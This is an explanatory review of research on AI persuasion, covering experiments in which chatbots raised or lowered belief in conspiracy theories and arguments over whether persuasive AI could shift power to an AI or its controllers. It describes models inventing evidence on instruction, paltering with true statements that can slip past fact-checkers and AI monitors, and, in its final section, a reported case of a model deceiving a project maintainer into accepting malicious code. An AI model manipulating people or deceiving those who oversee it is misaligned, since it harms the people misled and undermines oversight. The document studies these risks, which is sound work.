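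In the third bunking experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. In the bunking conversations, the share of the AI's supporting claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so GPT-4o could evidently distinguish many of its false claims from true ones.

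The smaller rise has two causes. In about 15% of bunking conversations, the AI didn't try to promote the theory. It often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, bunking kept 64% of its effect in the second experiment, or about 7.6 points. Together these come close to the overall result:

0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

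Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 of the roughly 7 points that bunking lost, and the AI changing sides accounts for the other 3. An operator who stopped the AI from changing sides could still raise belief by nearly 8 points while using mostly true claims.

The evidence for the truth constraint is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the first two results. The researchers recruited the third group separately rather than randomly assigning participants to the constrained or unconstrained AI. The third group was about 11 years younger on average, though age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed. The January version described all three experiments as preregistered, but the revision labels the third exploratory because the researchers had not registered it separately.

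### Misleading people with true statements

The constrained AI still raised belief, and most of its claims were true. Misleading someone in this way is called paltering, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' disregard for truth, defines as "literally true statements intended to mislead". An AI arguing that aircraft secretly spray the population could mention that planes have seeded clouds to make rain, and that the US Army once released test particles over American cities. Both facts are true, but they aren't evidence that the trails behind airliners are anything but condensation. A reader who hears only these facts may well conclude that the trails are something else.

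The AI also paltered in the first two experiments. Even when it was free to lie, most of its claims were accurate. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

A fact-checker who takes claims one at a time will miss this, because the misleading part is in the selection of claims and the missing context. One of the measures in *Machine Bullshit*, which compares what a model asserts with what it internally treats as true, would also miss it, because a paltering model asserts only things it treats as true. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found a similar weakness in automated deception detection. A language model from the French company Mistral often classified deceptive texts as truthful on the grounds that their claims were factually accurate. The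 finding comes from a single model and wasn't a test on AI persuaders, but it suggests that an AI monitor could miss misleading arguments for the same reason a fact-checker would. A better check would assess whether the whole argument supports its conclusion, which takes much more knowledge of the subject.

### Four newer models

The fourth experiment tested four models more advanced than GPT-4o, using their developers' default safety settings and again allowing them to invent evidence. The table compares their bunking conversations with GPT-4o's.

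| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
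| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, both raising and lowering belief. Their debunking lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points respectively. They wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o, so better arguments may not be the only reason for the larger effects. Making a higher share of false claims did not obviously make a model better at raising belief. Claude's share was about half of Gemini's, and Claude raised belief by more, though the two models differ in many other ways.

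GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6%. People who talked with it believed the theory less afterward. Its results resemble those of a strong version of the truth constraint, although the prompt didn't include one.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Bunking had a much smaller effect, with Claude and Grok each raising the share who would post in favour by just under 9 points, which was not quite significant, and Gemini having less effect than either. In conversations where the AI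 followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as bunking did.

Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading something false can damage their reputation. They infer that debunking bots might beat bunking bots on social media even if both are equally good at changing beliefs. This is a hopeful guess based on posts that nobody published, and the experiment didn't have the two kinds of bot compete.

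### Objections to the public-good view

In answer to Kerr's question, an AI that is free to lie can, on average, raise uncertain people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it. The case for AI persuasion as a public good therefore has to rest on people building and running the systems to favour the truth, rather than on truth being more persuasive. The remaining objections apply to that condition.

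One question is who decides what is true. DebunkBot's instructions are based on the premise that the user's theory is wrong. Few people would mind this when the theory is that the moon landing was faked, but participants in the bunking experiments also raised the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which many scientists and intelligence agencies have treated as an open question. A reader commenting on Tom Stafford's newsletter predicted more political pressure over which sources a model treats as reliable, since those sources influence what it counts as evidence.

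As a partial reply, the 2024 paper proposed publishing the AI's instructions and labelling its sources, which would at least let critics see what the AI is trying to do. Operators could also drop the instruction to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told to inform people without persuading them lowered belief just as much as one told to persuade. But the model would still have to judge the evidence, and it can judge badly when a story is new, as it did when it denied that Charlie Kirk had been murdered.

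Another objection is that people can't check the AI's claims while talking to it. In the first three bunking experiments, the AI made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation, and most conversations lasted less than six minutes. In her Bloomberg Opinion column *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*, Olson contrasts the early hopes for debunking chatbots with newer models that persuade "at the expense of the truth". She compares their method to the Gish gallop, a debating tactic of making more claims than an opponent can answer.

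Experience with an AI may not help either, unless people find out when it was wrong. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who never learned the correct answers accepted the AI's next answer 89% of the time after it had argued for four wrong answers, and 90% of the time after four right ones. Participants who learned the correct answer after each question came to rely on the misleading AI much less. In a later experiment with this feedback, a previously helpful AI talked people out of a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 21% for a previously unhelpful one.

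That reply is reasonable for subjects where the answer soon becomes clear. It fits conspiracy theories poorly, because believers seldom get a verdict they would accept. The immediate corrections in the bunking experiments show that people will abandon a false belief when someone exposes the deception, but someone has to notice the deception first. The people who are easiest to mislead may also be the least likely to check, since participants who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued.

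The last objection is that developers and operators may not keep the constraint. Whoever writes the prompt can delete a line about truthfulness, and Costello and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept that would not stop a determined person. A constraint that the developer builds into the model is harder for an operator to remove, and GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model can have one. But a developer can change a model's behaviour at any time. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to a newer version during data collection for the fourth experiment. Costello and colleagues call for deliberate design and policy oversight because default guardrails did not reliably stop models from promoting conspiracy theories. An operator who wanted to promote one could have avoided GPT-5.2's resistance by using any of the other three models.

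## The study as evidence about dangerous AI persuasion

Researchers who study the risks of AI also cite the 2024 experiments, but they focus on how much the chatbot could change people's minds, regardless of whether it was right. They worry that a malicious operator or a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could use the same ability against people.

### What risk researchers take from the study

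The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks for policymakers, reproduces part of a DebunkBot conversation about whether burning jet fuel could have brought down the World Trade Center. It appears next to a phishing email and an exchange in which another model deceived its supposed managers. In the caption, the report describes the debunking as potentially beneficial but also as a demonstration of AI's "capacity to change deeply held beliefs". It gives the effect as 16.5 points for all 2,190 participants. That is close to the first experiment's result but a little high for both experiments combined, since their average weighted by size is about 14.

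The writers also cite the study as evidence that AI's influence can last, but they ask for more research under realistic conditions. They link manipulation to AI systems escaping human control, but rely on other research for that link.

In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) are more worried. They examine how AI might persuade the people who make decisions about AI. In making their case, they cite the 2024 study only as an example of social science that measures changes in attitude. Their evidence for the danger comes from newer experiments, the long record of people falling for online deception, and one model's unprompted attempt to deceive someone.

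In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite the study as an example of the persuasive power that raises fears about AI. They cite it again when they suggest that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument from their own experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They warn that powerful groups with access to the most persuasive models could become even more powerful.

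### From a chatbot to a transfer of power

None of these writers bases a prediction of AI takeover on the DebunkBot study, but the study is a natural starting point for one. GPT-4 Turbo took under ten minutes to weaken beliefs that many psychologists had thought facts could hardly change. Later models are more capable, and developers could train them specifically to persuade. They can talk to millions of people at once, or to the same few leaders every day for months. Such a model might persuade a public or a government to hand over power, either to the AI or to whoever controls it. Convincing a narrow majority or one head of government might be enough.

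This argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on AI gaining any new kind of ability. But it relies on several inferences that go beyond what the study measured, and researchers have now tested some of them.

### How much better the persuaders are getting

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. At that rate, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest then available would be only about 3 points more persuasive.

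Post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second AI to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best. Using its predictions to choose replies raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Somebody who wanted a persuasive AI could therefore build one without using a leading company's model or being subject to its safeguards.

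The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to result from making so many claims, because telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive.

Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 had much the same effect as GPT-4 Turbo on DebunkBot's original task. But most of the newer models were better than GPT-4o at promoting conspiracy theories to undecided people, so gains in persuasion may depend on the task or the audience.

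Some writers on AI risk expect superhuman persuasion, meaning that AI would be far better at changing minds than the most skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how close AI is to this in experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders, except for the randomly chosen laypeople, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

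| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In text conversations between strangers, none of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage of writing more probably has a limit, because people can only read so much. It may also shrink when a persuader has to speak aloud or already knows the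 listener, but these experiments tested neither situation.

### From opinions to actions

The DebunkBot study recorded survey answers, and its one attempt to measure an action failed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI about one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. About seven minutes with the persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

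AI can also persuade people to give money. In the experiment with professional canvassers, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

AI can evidently affect what people do, which supports the alarming argument. But an AI's success at changing opinions didn't reliably predict its success at prompting action. Across 15 versions of the AI in the first petition experiment, the effects on support for a petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Giving people facts about the issue, which is close to DebunkBot's approach, was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though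 it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

These correlations compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so people who change their minds may still be more likely to act. But they do mean that we can't infer DebunkBot's effect on behaviour from its effect on belief ratings. The actions were also minor. Signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a right, a job or control of a government.

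### From false beliefs to well-founded ones

The facts usually supported DebunkBot's arguments, whereas an AI asking people to hand over power would have to overcome good reasons for refusing. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories come closer to this situation, but they tested only undecided people.

Elections offer another comparison because many voters have held their views for years and can defend them. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about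 six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release about the study.

Scientific American quotes Rand describing the shift as "not a huge effect". A 3-point rise in average preference does not mean 3% of voters changed sides, and many of those who moved probably still preferred their original candidate.

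The same team ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs and found an effect of more than 10 points. Most people had presumably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. The experiments differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that opinions people have already argued over are harder to change.

If so, an open request to put an AI in charge would face strong resistance, but smaller transfers of power might not. A proposal to let AI systems handle some technical part of government could be as unfamiliar to most voters as the psychedelics measure was, and their opinions about it could be as easy to change.

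### From one conversation to a long relationship

The study looks alarming partly because the 2024 effect lasted two months, but persuasion about politics has faded much faster. In the 2025 experiments with British adults, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters lasted that long.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, recontacting participants from the contest between AI and human experts five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. Debunking may last longer because believers who learn that a piece of evidence is wrong may not go back to it, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about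 politics.

Fading matters less if the persuader talks to the same person repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations as a question for future research. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their belief, while the other 40 changed it a lot early on and then partly reverted. Further messages did not steadily increase persuasion, but this is only weak evidence about repeated conversations, because each person had a single conversation, usually of only four turns.

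People also form attachments to AI, which a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot can't reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that tens of millions of people use AI companions and that some become strongly dependent on them. It also describes recent research in which people who had longer and more personal interactions with AI were more likely to find its output persuasive.

An AI that has known someone for months could also use what it has learned about them. So far, personal information has helped little. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the user added an average of 0.4 points, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. But the models received only a person's opinion, their explanation of it and, at most, nine facts such as age and party, so the results don't tell us much about an AI that knows someone's fears, debts and family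 quarrels.

### From the public to its leaders

The participants in all these studies were ordinary members of the public, so the results may not apply to leaders. Heads of government have advisers, rivals and legal limits on what they can give away, and many have spent their careers listening to people who want something from them. But a leader who uses AI to prepare for meetings and summarise documents already gives it more attention than an advertiser could get.

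Influence of that kind may depend more on trust than on argument. The *International AI Safety Report* lists an experiment in which an AI tried to make 108 people commit errors in realistic work with 40,000-word documents. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points within 30 minutes, even though they had $30 at stake. Nobody can check that much text in half an hour, so the participants, like many busy officials, had to rely on the AI or do without it.

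Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers about five scenarios in which AI persuades somebody with authority over AI development or security. The typical rating for four of the five was "realistic" or "very realistic", but they disagreed widely about which was the most dangerous. Those who gave low ratings tended to think about the obstacles, while those who gave high ratings tended to assume the AI had overcome them. Most of the eight already considered persuasion a top concern, so a broader group might well be more sceptical.

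### Competition and attention

Sceptics of mass persuasion point to a long record of disappointing campaigns. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. People ignore most of what campaigns send them, and what they do notice competes with messages from the other side. The AI experiments removed both obstacles by paying people to have a conversation and letting them hear from only one persuader. Mistakes may also matter more outside a survey, which gives people a reason to change their minds more slowly.

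A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a campaign got a tenth of the population to have one conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 experiments. If the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points some months later, average opinion across the whole population would have moved by:

0.10 × 1.9 = 0.19 points

That could still decide a very close vote, but it is nowhere near enough to bring a reluctant public round to giving up power.

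Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports the sceptics so far. The *International AI Safety Report* cites investigations by AI companies that found little sign that people widely shared the output of AI-powered influence operations. Only about 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading was AI-generated. But neither finding covers private conversations with chatbots, where a persuader like DebunkBot would work.

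The risk researchers can reasonably reply that getting people's attention is becoming less of a problem. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever controls a popular chatbot already has an audience. Telling users that they are reading AI-generated text is unlikely to protect them, since labels have not reduced the text's persuasive effect in experiments.

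Competition also works only if the competitors are independent. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could favour one side by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to it. If most of a country relied on two or three models, their owners could have more influence than any campaign. The same researchers note that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists against richer opponents. Those groups would still depend on the model's supplier, however.

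There is little direct evidence about what happens when AI persuaders compete for the same person. The closest evidence comes from the corrections in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, but the first AI could not reply to the second.

### An AI with aims of its own

In every persuasion experiment described so far, a person told the AI what to argue for. Someone who wants to use AI to gain power can do the same, so the misuse version of the argument requires no further assumption at this step. The takeover version also assumes a model that decides for itself to manipulate people.

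There is now one real case of a model doing something like this. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Nobody had told it to persuade anyone, and people noticed in time. According to Levy and colleagues, the institute has since built a simulated test for this behaviour, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency.

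The model was given the goal of passing the test and chose deception as the way to do so. This is weak evidence that models want power, but much better evidence that they may manipulate people to achieve other goals. A misaligned AI could do harm this way without seeking power. Ordinary training might encourage such manipulation, because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that this may reward a model for manipulating its users.

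Preventing manipulation is difficult because developers would first have to define it. Training a model to be truthful can backfire if the model learns subtler deceptions that its trainers miss, and a rule against changing firmly held beliefs would also prohibit DebunkBot. Developers have begun to include the problem in their risk assessments. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 lists social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to gain access or information, as a possible contributor to several of the main dangers it considers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions persuasion in its report on frontier risks, but Levy and colleagues note that the report does not explore the subject.
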